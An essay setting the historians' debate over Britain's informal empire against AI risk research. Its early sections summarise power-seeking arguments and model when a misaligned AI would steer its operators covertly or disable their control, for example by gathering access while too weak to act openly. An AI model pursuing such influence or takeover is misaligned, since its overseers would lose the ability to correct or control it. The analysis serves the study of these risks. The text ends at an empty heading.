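# Why a powerful agent might prefer informal influence to overt takeover

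## Informal influence, overt takeover and the question that links empires to AI

A state that wants a foreign port to serve its trade can annex it, landing soldiers and installing a governor to set the tariffs. Or it can lend the port money, buy up the rest of the port's debt, and make each new loan depend on a right to choose the customs officers. The port keeps its council, courts and flag, but the creditor's nominees collect the duties, and the council will have trouble raising its next loan if it votes for a tariff the creditor dislikes.

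Historians and political scientists have long argued over why empires used informal influence or overt takeover. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI face a similar question. An AI system working against the intentions of the people running it might try to remove their control, or it might leave them in charge and influence their decisions.

The creditor exercises informal influence, which means steering another party's decisions through trade, credit, advice, dependence or pressure while that party keeps its formal authority. Annexation is one form of overt takeover, which means openly removing or overriding that authority, by force or by disabling the party's means of control. Formal rule is the government that follows, whether by annexation or by colonial administration.

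### A scale of control

These are points on a scale. The political scientist Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, arranged security relations between states from alliance to empire. Where a relationship falls depends on who has residual control, which is the right to decide whatever the two sides' agreements leave open. Allies each keep that right, while in an empire the dominant state holds it. According to Wikisum's *Lake*, an archived set of graduate reading notes, Lake set out to explain why, in similar circumstances after 1945, the United States chose an alliance with Western Europe and the Soviet Union chose an informal empire in Eastern Europe.

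Formal dominion, at the top of the scale, is fairly easy to define. Thompson (1992), in *Informal Empire?*, describes it as control through "annexation and constitutional subordination". Lower down, it is harder to say where influence becomes control. The usual answer comes from Michael Doyle's *Empires* (1986), as quoted in Wikisum's *Doyle*: in an empire, formal or informal, one state "controls the effective political sovereignty of another political society". It can gain that control through force, political collaboration, or economic, social or cultural dependence.

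Doyle does not count dependence alone as empire. A dependent country can go its own way, though it suffers consequences for doing so. An imperial power can also overcome resistance by force, which guarantees the result. Doyle requires that this control last ten to twenty years, and compares the difference between brief and lasting control to that between a stickup and slavery. In the introduction to the book, which Postcolonial Brittany reproduces in part, Doyle holds that the weakness of the subordinate society needs explaining as much as the strength and motives of the dominant one.

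*Forestry as Foreign Policy* (Barton and Bennett, 2010), a study of Britain and the teak forests of northern Siam, sets a stricter test for informal empire. It defines informal empire as a "willing and successful attempt" by a country's business and political leaders to gain control of land, resources or people abroad. To use the term, a historian must show that the stronger country exerted legal control outside its own territory (for example, by having its merchants answer to their own consuls instead of local judges), dominated the local economy in practice, and strongly influenced the policies that mattered to its interests. The port's creditor meets the economic condition and probably the policy condition, but it won't meet the legal one until its merchants get their own courts.

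Writing about China in *British Informal Empire*, Dean lists the means of informal influence as gunboat diplomacy, political coercion, internal interference, economic constraints and unfair competitive advantage. As gunboat diplomacy shows, informal influence can involve threats of force. It is still informal because the weaker government stays in office and continues signing official documents.

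The scale also applies to AI, except that an overt takeover by an AI system need not involve governing. A state that takes over a port normally goes on to govern it. An AI system that disabled its operators' means of switching it off would have carried out an overt takeover by overriding their authority, even if it set up no government.

### Why researchers expect some AI systems to seek power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an AI agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can become the core of such an agent. A user gives the model an objective, the model plans how to achieve it, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

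A misaligned AI acts as if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives several small examples. In one, developers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top, so it learned to stand the red block on end. The reward did not capture what the developers wanted. In another, the reward was sound but the agent learned the wrong goal. It had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

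The worry that AI systems will seek power rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final aim. A system can't finish its tasks if someone has switched it off, and money, computing power and information help with most tasks. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from correction because they are useful for many goals. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, sets out a simple version of the argument. AI systems may come to outperform people in many domains, outnumber them, and sit inside military and economic systems. Some will choose actions because they promote a goal, and since more money or power usually promotes a goal further, such systems might not stop at a modest amount. Bales is laying out this argument more than endorsing it, and guesses that AI will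 not seek power insatiably.

Thorstad thinks the argument combines claims that need separate support. Thorstad accepts that power would help agents achieve many of their goals, but this does not show that they will seek it, because an agent normally has several goals and some of them limit how it pursues the others. Thorstad has uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. For a catastrophe, a wide range of agents would also have to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

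The best-known formal support for the expectation is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simple example, an agent can enter either a room, where it can move among several states, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each state has a reward, and the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way. Most shuffles put the highest reward somewhere other than the shutdown state, so most of them favour the room. The general result compares two moves that lead into separate regions. If the agent's possible futures in the first region include a relabelled copy of all its possible futures in the second, then moving into the first is optimal under at least as many shuffles as moving into the second, regardless of how much the agent discounts the future.

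Thorstad accepts the mathematics and disputes what researchers draw from it, on three grounds.

- The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step, that agents would pile up resources at the expense of everyone else.
- A designer could swap the shutdown state for a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad names Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns. By the same counting, most agents should walk in, and the danger has a cheap fix. If clever agents would instead see that Dreamland is shutdown under another name, then counting states was a poor guide to their behaviour all along.
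- An agent acts on the rewards it has, and shuffled versions of them move it nowhere. The count matters only if developers could easily have ended up building one of the shuffled agents.

An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that the models make few assumptions about the people who design AI systems, even though the designers' choices are much of what anyone wants to know about. Thorstad also objects that the models treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons not to.

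These objections seriously weaken the step from theorem to forecast, but they are weaker as reassurance. Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model's answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can represent those reasons, but a system's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how it would act if it had the means.

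Tarsney asks when the expectation holds, treating power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to take the wider option, and almost certain to take it if it extends the range in every direction. Real choices are rarely like this, since most of them remove some possibilities while adding others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal will care about avoiding a few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless will care about making a rare good one more likely, so the two can rank the same pair of positions differently.

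The result is most informative when an agent could gain near-absolute power, because nearly any agent would want the ability to bring about nearly any outcome. It predicts rather little in a world of many strong parties, where a bid for power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values. Victorian Britain, which had rivals on every ocean, was in this second situation, and AI systems may be too, at least for some time.

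### When influence would be the better option, and who would notice

Tarsney leaves for others the calculation of how likely an agent is to reach for power when its chance of success is limited and failure is expensive. Informal influence enters at exactly this point, as the thing the agent could have instead. Let u(T) be the value to the agent of a successful takeover, u(F) the value of a failed one, u(I) the value of influence, and p the probability that a takeover fails. An agent that maximises expected value prefers influence when

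u(I) > (1 − p) · u(T) + p · u(F).

If a successful takeover is worth 1, a failed one 0 and influence 0.8, the agent needs a better than 80 percent chance of success before takeover becomes attractive. The first part of the question is therefore when the agent would do better with influence. This is the case when influence already gives it most of what takeover would, when takeover is too likely to fail, or when failure would do the agent too much harm.

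A power may "prefer" informal influence because it is content with it or because it cannot get more. Gallagher and Robinson, the historians who made informal empire a standard term, held that British governments would rather work informally wherever they could. According to Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, John Darwin holds instead that informal influence was the most that Victorian governments could exert in such places, and less than they wanted. In the inequality, the first view corresponds to a high u(I) and the second to a high p. A contented creditor and a deterred one can behave identically for decades, but if the port's defences fail, the deterred one may seize it.

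The second part of the question is whether observers would notice. Annexation is obvious, but informal influence consists of loans, appointments and advice, all of which can also be innocent. It can also change what people want. Bales observes that AI systems could shape human preferences and beliefs and so affect the course of civilisation indirectly, with people still making the decisions. Bales distinguishes this from outright loss of human influence over those decisions but thinks it raises similar issues. Deference makes influence even harder to notice. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that any one of them could have any topping by suggesting it, which gives each of them complete power over the order without taking anything from the others.

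What an observer ought to look for depends on which of three situations obtains, and they are easy to confuse.

Influence may be a lasting substitute for takeover. A creditor state that collects another country's customs duties every year may have no plan to invade, because annexation would bring it little more. An AI system in this position would keep steering its operators' decisions without trying to disable its off switch.

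Influence may be preparation for takeover. The creditor uses its customs officers to survey the harbour, befriend the garrison and learn who would resist. An AI system might similarly gather access, allies and money while it was still too weak to act openly. At first, this can look the same as influence used as a substitute for takeover. The same agent can also switch from one to the other without changing its goals, only because p has fallen.

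Influence may also accumulate without anyone seeking it. A dozen merchants might each lend to the port to earn interest, and after thirty years the council can no longer refuse them anything. Attard cites Colin Newbury's distinction between influence that a government backs and influence that, like the merchants', grows out of trade and investment independently of any government. Barton and Bennett's definition requires a willing attempt at control, so it would exclude the merchants. The corresponding worry for AI is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society as they come to rely on AI step by step. This can happen without a misaligned system, so a search for hidden motives would find nothing even if humans had lost most of their influence.

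Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Archives preserve the reasons for lending or annexing that officials chose to write down. Case histories show the order of events, such as a default followed by a military landing, though historians favour cases in which something happened. Economic theory derives conditions under which influence beats rule, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions. Statistics can compare the average returns of many interventions, but states pick their targets, so it is hard to separate the effects of an intervention from the reasons for choosing that country. Most models of AI choice assume, like the inequality above, an agent that weighs expected values, and actual systems may not resemble such an agent. Experiments show what particular AI systems do when a tester sets up the opportunity. Usage records show how far people already rely on AI in ordinary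 life, but usually reveal little about why a system behaved as it did.

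## The historians' debate over informal empire

Until the 1950s, most historians of the British Empire measured it by its colonies. John Seeley and other late-Victorian writers, who wanted to bind the settler colonies closer to Britain, saw the empire as a family of territories under one constitution and judged each period by whether it added territories. Their radical opponents used the same measure. The economist J. A. Hobson, in 1902, and later Lenin attributed imperialism to capitalists' search for places to invest, and dated it to the years after 1880, when Britain annexed large parts of Africa.

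The two camps therefore agreed on the chronology. From about 1840 to 1870, when British faith in free trade was strongest, politicians supposedly thought colonies were a burden and expected them to leave the empire. After 1880 foreign tariffs threatened British exports, free trade lost its appeal, and the government began seizing territory. Both camps measured imperialism by annexations, so they left out countries that stayed independent, however much those countries owed to London.

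Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, argued that this chronology was wrong about both its earlier and later periods. They slightly simplified their opponents' views, since Lenin had also written about semi-colonies and, as Thompson notes, counted Argentina's financial dependence on London as a form of national dependence.

They also did not invent the term "informal empire", which Attard traces to Charles Fay, a Cambridge economic historian writing during the Great Depression. In 1932 Britain put duties on imports and gave goods from the empire better terms. This raised an awkward question about countries such as Argentina that had built their economies on the British market without belonging to the empire. Fay wrote that year of "economic power, verging on empire", and in lectures at Oxford in 1933 he described Britain's choice as "Canada or the Argentine: formal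 empire or informal empire".

Fay's informal empire was mostly the work of merchants and shipping lines, with distant support from the navy. The Australian historian Keith Hancock insisted in 1940 that it was an empire only metaphorically, and preferred to call it a great commercial republic whose members traded as equals. Gallagher and Robinson gave Fay's term a political meaning. They argued that British governments used political pressure to help trade, and that the trade then gave those governments more political influence. Most of the later dispute is about whether they were justified in making the term political.

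### Gallagher and Robinson's argument

They began with the annexations that the older chronology had trouble explaining. Between 1841 and 1851, a decade of supposed indifference to empire, Britain took Hong Kong, Labuan, New Zealand, Natal, the Gold Coast, Sind and the Punjab. Over the next twenty years it added Oudh, Lower Burma, Lagos and other territories. In 1865 a committee made a strong case for giving up all but one of the West African settlements, but officials were enlarging them while it sat.

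They then looked at where British money, people and exports went. Between 1815 and 1880 Britons built up about £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than one-sixth of it inside the formal empire. Over 20 million people emigrated from the British Isles between 1812 and 1914, nearly 70 percent of them to places outside the empire. The empire did not buy much more than a third of Britain's exports in any year of the nineteenth century. A historian who studied only the colonies would therefore miss most of British expansion.

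These figures show that British business could do without colonies, but not that Britain had any hold over the places where the money went. Gallagher and Robinson knew this and gave the United States as a counterexample. British business had turned the cotton South into something like a colonial economy, and British investors hoped to do the same with the Midwest, but American industrialists campaigned successfully for tariffs and Britain could do nothing about it.

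The political part of the case rests on what ministers did. Between 1852 and 1877 Britain did not govern the two Boer republics, inland states of Dutch-speaking settlers in southern Africa, but it kept them away from the sea. It had annexed Natal in 1843, and in the 1860s it kept the Boers out of Delagoa Bay and St Lucia Bay. In 1860 it also blocked a union between the republics, which continued to depend on British ports. Because Britain had annexed one strip of coast, it did not need to annex the interior. Gallagher and Robinson drew their best-known rule from this: "By informal means if possible, or by formal annexations when necessary".

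They found the same reluctance to govern after 1880. In 1888, when campaigners pressed the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to help missions in Nyasaland, he answered that Britain would be "risking tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain". Ministers tried cheaper methods first. They recognised other powers' claims in Africa in return for guarantees of free trade, which left those powers to pay for governing, and they licensed private companies to run whole regions. On this reading, the late Victorians annexed more often than their predecessors because informal methods failed more often.

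The most interesting part of the article is its account of how influence could last without a governor. The navy or a treaty opened a market, and the people who then prospered from the trade kept it open. After the navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil, out of Napoleon's reach, the British representative there extracted a treaty in 1810 that set a lower tariff on British goods than on goods from Portugal itself, with no time limit. Later in the century Britain seldom needed such methods in the larger Latin American states, because landowners and merchants who lived by exporting worked in local politics, for their own reasons, to preserve the conditions that foreign trade required. Historians call such people collaborating elites, meaning local people whose position depends on the stronger party and through whom that party gets its way.

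### What decided the form of control

Gallagher and Robinson treated formal and informal empire as differing in degree, and thought that a region could slip from one to the other. They named six conditions on which the form of control depended:

- the territory's economic value
- the strength of its political structure
- its rulers' readiness to collaborate with British commercial or strategic aims
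- its society's ability to undergo economic change without outside control
- how far politics at home and abroad allowed Britain to intervene
- how far European rivals left Britain a free hand.

Informal influence worked best where the local state was moderately strong, with a government that could keep a promise to foreigners but would have lost a lot by refusing to make one. Tropical Africa, in their view, had few large and strong states through which Britain could work, and rivals were closing in, so Britain turned to formal rule. In Argentina and Brazil, the state became solid enough to protect foreign property and honour its contracts, so influence was sufficient. The United States was stronger still and escaped both formal rule and informal influence.

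Foreign pressure could also leave a state too weak for informal influence to work. British officials regarded China's weakness after the Taiping Rebellion, the civil war of the 1850s and 1860s, as an embarrassment and worked to prop up the government in Peking. In Egypt, foreign loans and financial control helped wreck the government through which Britain hoped to work, and a short military expedition in 1882 became a long occupation.

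Gallagher and Robinson did not say how much each condition on their list counted or what happens when conditions conflict, so the list fits almost any outcome. Any annexation can be explained by saying that informal means had failed, and any decision not to annex by saying that they had been enough. "Refusals to annex are no proof of reluctance to control," they wrote. That is true, but such refusals don't prove that Britain had control either. A fair test would score the conditions before looking at the outcome. Theorists such as Lake and Jeffry Frieden later tried to turn similar considerations into predictions.

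### How much British governments did, and could do

In 1953 the Canadian historian H. S. Ferns published an article on Britain's informal empire in Argentina, but he later turned against the political version of the idea. According to Attard, Ferns argued in 1960 that if imperialism means control through political power, the verdict on Britain in Argentina must be "Not Guilty". Closer criticism began with D. C. M. Platt, an Oxford historian of British trade and diplomacy. His *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations* (1968) replied to Gallagher and Robinson fifteen years after their original article.

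Platt argued that British governments rarely intervened for traders and investors. The Foreign Office wanted British merchants to have the same access as anyone else and generally left them to bear their own losses. He also argued that Britain had less to protect than the informal empire thesis required. According to *D. C. M. Platt the Anatomy of Autonomy*, a reply to his work, Platt held that Spanish America in its first half-century of independence "stood outside the currents of world trade and finance".

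Platt also disputed the evidence that lenders had exploited the new republics. In 1824 Mexico sold bonds with a face value of £3.2 million, paying 5 percent, at £58 per £100 of face value. It had to sell at a discount because it offered less interest than the market demanded. A buyer who paid £58 received £5 a year, a return of about 8.6 percent. A second Mexican loan, in 1825, paid 6 percent and sold at 85.75, a return of about 7 percent. Platt (1980), in *Dependency in Nineteenth-Century Latin America*, considered both within the market rates of the time. The terms were harsh because Mexico was a risky borrower, and lenders did not need to coerce it to get them.

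Gallagher and Robinson had already given a partial answer. They cited interventions for bondholders in Guatemala and Colombia in the 1870s, and in Mexico and Honduras between 1910 and 1914. They also expected interventions to be rare in the countries that mattered most, because a government that already cooperates does not need to be coerced. But Platt's explanation also implies few interventions, so counting them cannot show which side is right.

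Platt largely won the argument about the middle of the century, though. Hopkins (1994), in *Informal Empire in Argentina*, is sympathetic to the idea of informal empire but still accepts that Gallagher and Robinson exaggerated British influence in Argentina before about 1870. This concession seriously weakens their thesis, because they had placed the high point of informal empire in those years.

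John Darwin doubts that Britain had a consistent policy. Gallagher and Robinson's argument depends on officials weighing costs and benefits and choosing the cheapest method that will do. In *Widening The Gap*, Darwin instead finds a series of reversals. British governments twice advanced the frontier in southern Africa and then pulled it back between 1842 and 1881. Governors in India ignored London's vetoes on annexation and received grudging approval afterwards, and British forces invaded Afghanistan in 1879 after someone misread a telegram. Missionaries, settlers and anti-slavery campaigners also pulled policy in directions that had little to do with trade.

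Darwin adds that Britain was often too weak to choose. In Latin America the navy could blockade a port for a time, but there is little evidence that it could impose economic change on Argentina, Peru or Brazil. If so, we can infer almost nothing about whether ministers would have liked to annex Argentina from the fact that Britain didn't.

China offers better evidence of a preference, because Britain had recently won two wars there. In 1862 British merchants wanted to turn Shanghai into a free port. Dean reports that the British minister in China and the Foreign Office both refused, because forcing the Chinese government to agree would have lost more goodwill than the port was worth to trade. Officials also dreaded acquiring a second India, with all its liabilities, and did not want to provoke the other European powers. So they held back partly because they were content with the trade they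 had, and partly because they feared governance costs, meaning the burdens of controlling another party directly, including administration, policing and resistance. The episode supports Gallagher and Robinson's view of what ministers wanted better than anything in Latin America does.

### Finance and the City of London

P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins next revised the account of who exercised influence, in a two-volume history of British imperialism published in 1993. According to the summary in the blog post *Cain-Hopkins After 20 Years*, they argued that the "gentlemanly capitalists" of the City of London, London's financial district, had the most influence over British policy, rather than manufacturers or farmers.

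The evidence a historian should look for depends on whether manufacturers or financiers drove British policy. Tariffs that favoured British cloth would suggest manufacturers, while debts paid on time, a stable currency and secure property would suggest financiers. If financiers drove policy, a country might tax British cloth heavily without hurting the interest that mattered. The financial explanation also changes the dates of British influence. British lending to Latin America took off in the 1880s, when Britain's industrial lead was shrinking, so influence through finance could grow in the period when, according to Gallagher and Robinson, Britain was losing ground to rivals and annexing territory in self-defence.

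Darwin objects that the City had no single purpose, and he reports that most historians who have considered the question agree. Competing firms controlled British capital, and they could all make the same demands of a borrower without any of them having planned it. Those demands put the borrower under pressure, but it is hard to call that pressure a policy of the British state.

### Argentina as the test case

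If Britain had an informal empire in Latin America, Argentina should have been part of it. Platt's export figures for 1913 imply that Argentina and Brazil together bought about two-thirds of British exports to the region. Gallagher and Robinson put British investment in Latin America that year at £999 million, more than a quarter of all British investment abroad, and most of it was in countries such as these two. The £999 million figure is probably too high. Platt warns that such estimates count securities on the London Stock Exchange as British, although an editor calculated in 1875 that foreigners owned nearly half of them.

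Thompson assessed the Argentine case by how much indirect power Britain exercised, how the two countries divided the gains, and what part collaborating elites played. Hopkins sets out these three measures before replying.

On the first, Thompson judged that Britain had very little influence before the 1870s and did not control Argentine economic affairs even after that. British banks had foreign competitors, and American firms moved into meat-packing in 1907. The debt crisis of 1890 started with a crash in Argentina itself, and Britain had to make concessions to get its money back. On the division of gains, Thompson found that both countries profited and that exporting was Argentina's most promising route to development. On elites, Thompson found that Argentine landowners and politicians acted in their own interests. General Rosas, who dominated the country for much of the period from 1829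 to 1852, cultivated foreign ties because they suited him and had not been tricked into it. Thompson concluded that Argentina kept its autonomy down to 1914 and that the informal empire there was "in essence a myth" (quoted in Attard). Thompson later softened this view a little, allowing that the idea was still worth debating.

Hopkins replies that listing what Britain did not control is of limited use without saying what Britain wanted. Britain wanted Argentina to be safe for investment and to pay its debts. French and German banks could not seriously compete with London in financing the country. Losing the meat-packing plants to Americans may have helped British lenders, because new export markets brought in the revenue that paid the interest.

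The other two measures are weaker. Whether Argentina gained concerns the effects of dependence, and Hopkins thinks Thompson imported the question from a different debate, over whether foreign capital had kept Latin America poor. A stronger party can pursue its own interests in a way that also benefits the weaker one. The concept of a collaborating elite already implies that its members act for themselves, so finding that they did is no objection. Hopkins is right on both points, because Gallagher and Robinson never claimed that collaborators were dupes or that Argentina lost by the arrangement.

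To make a positive case, Hopkins borrows a distinction from Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. Relational power is the power to win a particular bargain. Structural power is the power to set the choices and rules under which others bargain. It comes from control over credit, production, security, or knowledge and beliefs. Thompson's evidence is mostly about bargains, and Argentina won some of them. Hopkins answers that Argentina played its hand as well as it could, but "Britain dealt the cards".

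The Baring crisis is the main example. Argentina had borrowed at fixed interest but had to pay from fluctuating export earnings. In 1890 it could no longer be sure of paying, which threatened Barings, the London bank most exposed to its debts. President Juárez Celman fell from office, and Argentina and its creditors reached a settlement in 1893 after long negotiations. Every later administration advertised its commitment to sound banking. Argentina resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year early, and returned to the gold standard in 1899. The crisis had brought down two of the largest Argentine banks and left the British-owned London and River Plate Bank unassailable. To meet the terms of the settlement, the government sold parts of the state railway system to foreign, mostly British, companies, ending its attempt to build a national network.

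Argentina had little choice of creditor. It had looked for money in the United States in 1892 and failed to get it. The American consul in Buenos Aires then reported that the British were as deeply involved in everything "except politics" as if Argentina had been one of their colonies.

Hopkins thinks the consul's remark points in the right direction, but the exception is large. The evidence shows that Argentine governments did what their creditors wanted on debt, currency and railways, but not that British ministers gave them orders or that creditors decided matters far from finance. Hopkins therefore concludes only that Britain practised informal imperialism in Argentina, in the sense that it eroded parts of Argentine sovereignty. Whether this amounted to an informal empire, he says, would depend on what happened in foreign policy, defence, education and information, which historians had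 not yet researched.

### Telling influence from ordinary trade

Small countries everywhere borrow from large ones and try to keep their lenders happy, so a loan or a low tariff does not prove pressure. The historians' dispute over Argentina lasted so long partly because the two sides disagreed about what would count as proof.

By a common standard, taken from the political scientist Robert Dahl, power is the ability to make people act differently from how they would otherwise have acted. The standard works well where the pressure is visible. Brazil's treaty of 1810 is hard to explain as ordinary commerce, since a Portuguese court would not normally tax Portuguese goods more heavily than British ones. But applying the standard requires knowing what the weaker party would have done if left alone, and it misses the influence of a creditor whose wishes the borrower has learned to anticipate.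 Hopkins would therefore widen it to include helping others do what they could not have done unaided, and changing what they want by example. Steven Lukes, a theorist whom Thompson cites, went further and counted cases in which one party keeps a conflict off the agenda so well that the other never notices its own interests. If the definition is widened far enough, it treats every satisfied customer as being under the seller's power.

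Another possible mark of control is harm to the weaker party. For Dean, an informal empire exists only if the stronger country applies pressure from outside the market, subordinates the other to its disadvantage, and profits as a result. By this definition, China was not part of Britain's informal empire. It took only 4.1 percent of British exports in 1870, an unusually good year, and its central government received no British loan until 1876. Even the opium trade was hard to count as simply a gain or a loss for China. Britain forced China to legalise opium imports in 1858, but the drug then carried higher duties than other foreign goods and brought the Chinese treasury considerable revenue.

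Yet Dean's own evidence includes many occasions when Chinese officials gave way. They let British traders ship beans from the northern ports, which the trade regulations expressly forbade. They also let the traders deal in strategic goods, despite having good reason to fear that the goods would reach the Taiping rebels. These concessions show British influence, whatever they did for British profits. Dean shows that influence can be extensive and still disappoint the country that exercises it. Robinson and Gallagher came to a similar view. In an extract from their 1961 book, reproduced on Victorian Web, they call the results of free-trade imperialism among non-European peoples "disappointing, even disquieting".

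Unequal dependence is much easier to measure. In 1913 Argentina did about 28 percent of its foreign trade with Britain but accounted for less than 5 percent of Britain's. By 1914 foreigners, mainly the British, owned about half of Argentina's fixed assets apart from land. A rupture would plainly have hurt Argentina more, which gave the British leverage, meaning they could withhold something Argentina needed or harm it in other ways. But these figures don't show whether the British used that leverage. Foreign investment in a country also doesn't track foreign control. Darwin estimates that British investment in 1880 came to about 6 shillings a head in India, which Britain ruled outright, and about £10 a head in Canada, which largely governed itself.

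The most convincing evidence of informal influence comes from decisions on which the two sides wanted different things. In the nineteenth century Britain bought a great deal of grain from Russia and wanted Russia to adopt free trade. Russia refused, and Britain could not force it to. According to Gallagher and Robinson, the British then encouraged grain from the Ottoman Empire instead, because they had pushed the government in Constantinople into a liberal trade policy. Britain wanted much the same thing from both governments and got it from the one it could put under pressure. There are only two cases, so other differences between the empires might explain the result, but the comparison is better evidence of influence than any volume of trade.

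Open disagreements of this kind become scarcer as influence becomes more effective. An Argentine finance minister who expected London to object to a tariff would not propose it, and the newspapers would have nothing to report. A historian would need the minister's own papers to find the abandoned draft and the reason for abandoning it. Dean complained that studies of informal empire relied too much on attitudes in Britain and too little on events overseas. British archives can show what officials in London hoped for, and Hopkins is right that historians need to know this to judge whether those officials succeeded. But these archives are much less likely to record what a government in Buenos Aires decided not to try.

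A change in the weaker party's options would also help distinguish pressure from conviction. If Argentina adopted orthodox finance because it depended on London for credit, its policy should have loosened once another lender appeared, but a new lender would have made little difference if its leaders believed in orthodox finance anyway. Argentina approached the United States in 1892, which might have provided the comparison had the Americans agreed to lend.

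## Cases in which influence turned into rule

A power that works through local people can lose its influence when they stop cooperating. Ronald Robinson built a theory on this point in his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. According to Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues in *Cooperation and Empire*, he wanted to explain how a few European officials had managed to steer the large and varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites later persuaded the Europeans to leave. He argued that the Europeans drew much of their power from those societies, where local collaborators helped create the empires, kept them running and eventually helped dissolve them.

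On this account, a collaborating ruler has to keep two bargains at once. The ruler gives foreigners trade, loan payments and security for their property, and gets credit, weapons or diplomatic backing in return. But the ruler needs the loyalty of landlords, soldiers, clergy and taxpayers at home, who often bear the burden of these concessions. If the foreigners take too much and give too little, the ruler either loses authority at home or keeps it by turning against the foreigners. The stronger power must then give up its interests, find another collaborator or take over the government.

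Annexation follows when influence fails, as Gallagher and Robinson argued, but it doesn't end the dependence on local people. Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, whom Bührer and colleagues quote, point out that empires could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors of their own. A governor can appoint and dismiss local officials more easily than a foreign consul can, but still needs them.

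The theory, like the 1953 list of conditions, can explain almost any annexation after the fact, so a test of it must include cases where collaborators failed and no takeover followed. Bührer and colleagues think Robinson divided people too neatly into colonisers and colonised and paid too much attention to elites. They also warn that imperial agents collected testimonials of consent from local representatives, often by coercion, to justify expansion to rivals and to their own governments. A ruler's signature on a treaty is therefore poor evidence that the ruler was willing.

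### Bengal, 1757 to 1765

In 1750 the English East India Company was one of several European companies that bought textiles in Bengal, among the richest provinces of the Mughal Empire. The province's governor, the nawab, ruled in the emperor's name but took few orders from Delhi. An imperial grant of 1717 exempted the Company from customs duties in return for a small yearly payment. The Company's employees stretched the exemption to cover their private trade, which cost the nawab revenue.

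Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab in 1756 and captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta that June. Robert Clive retook it with troops from Madras, then joined a plot against the nawab. The other plotters included Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and the Jagat Seths, a banking family that financed the provincial government. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive's force of about 3,000 men faced a much larger army, but much of it followed Mir Jafar and did not fight.

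After this victory, the Company made Mir Jafar nawab instead of annexing Bengal, and he kept the court, the judges and the title. But he had promised the Company and its officers more money than his treasury could supply, and he had to assign them the revenue of whole districts. By 1760 he could not keep up the payments, so the Company's council in Calcutta replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who ceded three districts.

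Mir Qasim moved his capital further from Calcutta, trained a new army and tried to make British private traders pay duties. When they refused, he abolished the duties for everyone, which ended the British advantage over Indian merchants. The Company went to war with him in 1763 and restored Mir Jafar. In October 1764, at Buxar, it defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the emperor, Shah Alam. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in exchange for 2.6 million rupees a year.

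The collaborators here failed in both of the ways Robinson describes. Mir Jafar lost his ability to govern because the Company took the money he needed. Mir Qasim tried to recover that ability and became the Company's enemy. The Company's employees had little reason to moderate their demands, since each new nawab gave them large presents.

There is no good evidence that anyone in 1757 planned to govern Bengal. In January 1759, however, Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war against France, that the Company could take the province with little difficulty. He added that so large a territory might be too much for a trading company and suggested that the British state take an interest. Pitt did not act on the proposal.

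The Company's directors in London wanted textiles and dividends, and complained about the cost of its wars. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, so the council there usually acted first. In 1765 Clive forecast a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million from the diwani, and the news overcame the directors' reluctance. Shareholders voted themselves higher dividends, and from 1767 the British government claimed £400,000 a year. The forecast left out much of the cost of governing. A severe famine struck in 1769 and 1770, military spending grew, and by 1772 the Company was asking the government for a loan.

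Even the diwani did not mark a clean change from influence to rule. The Company left an Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, to run the revenue administration until 1772, and the nawab still had nominal charge of criminal justice. Educated Bengalis went on serving the new power while criticising it. Bührer and colleagues describe Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had worked for the Mughals and the nawabs. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s, but he wrote that the Company's corrupt officials were draining Bengal's wealth at the expense of its nobility and people, and he doubted that the British would ever understand Indian principles of government.

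Contemporaries could have seen several signs before 1765. The Company had installed a nawab three times in six years, collected revenue in a growing number of districts, and used it to pay an army on which the nawab depended. Mir Qasim evidently saw them, since he moved his capital out of the Company's easy reach and built an army that did not need its support.

The same signs were not always followed by annexation. Hyderabad, in southern India, stayed formally independent while the Company's influence there grew. Bührer's chapter in *Cooperation and Empire* finds that the first British representatives at its court had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic customs, and that its ruler, the Nizam, cooperated on condition that the British supply troops to use against his Indian enemies. In 1853 the Company took over the administration of one of his provinces, Berar, to pay for such troops. But the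 Nizams kept their throne throughout British rule in India.

### Egypt, 1876 to 1914

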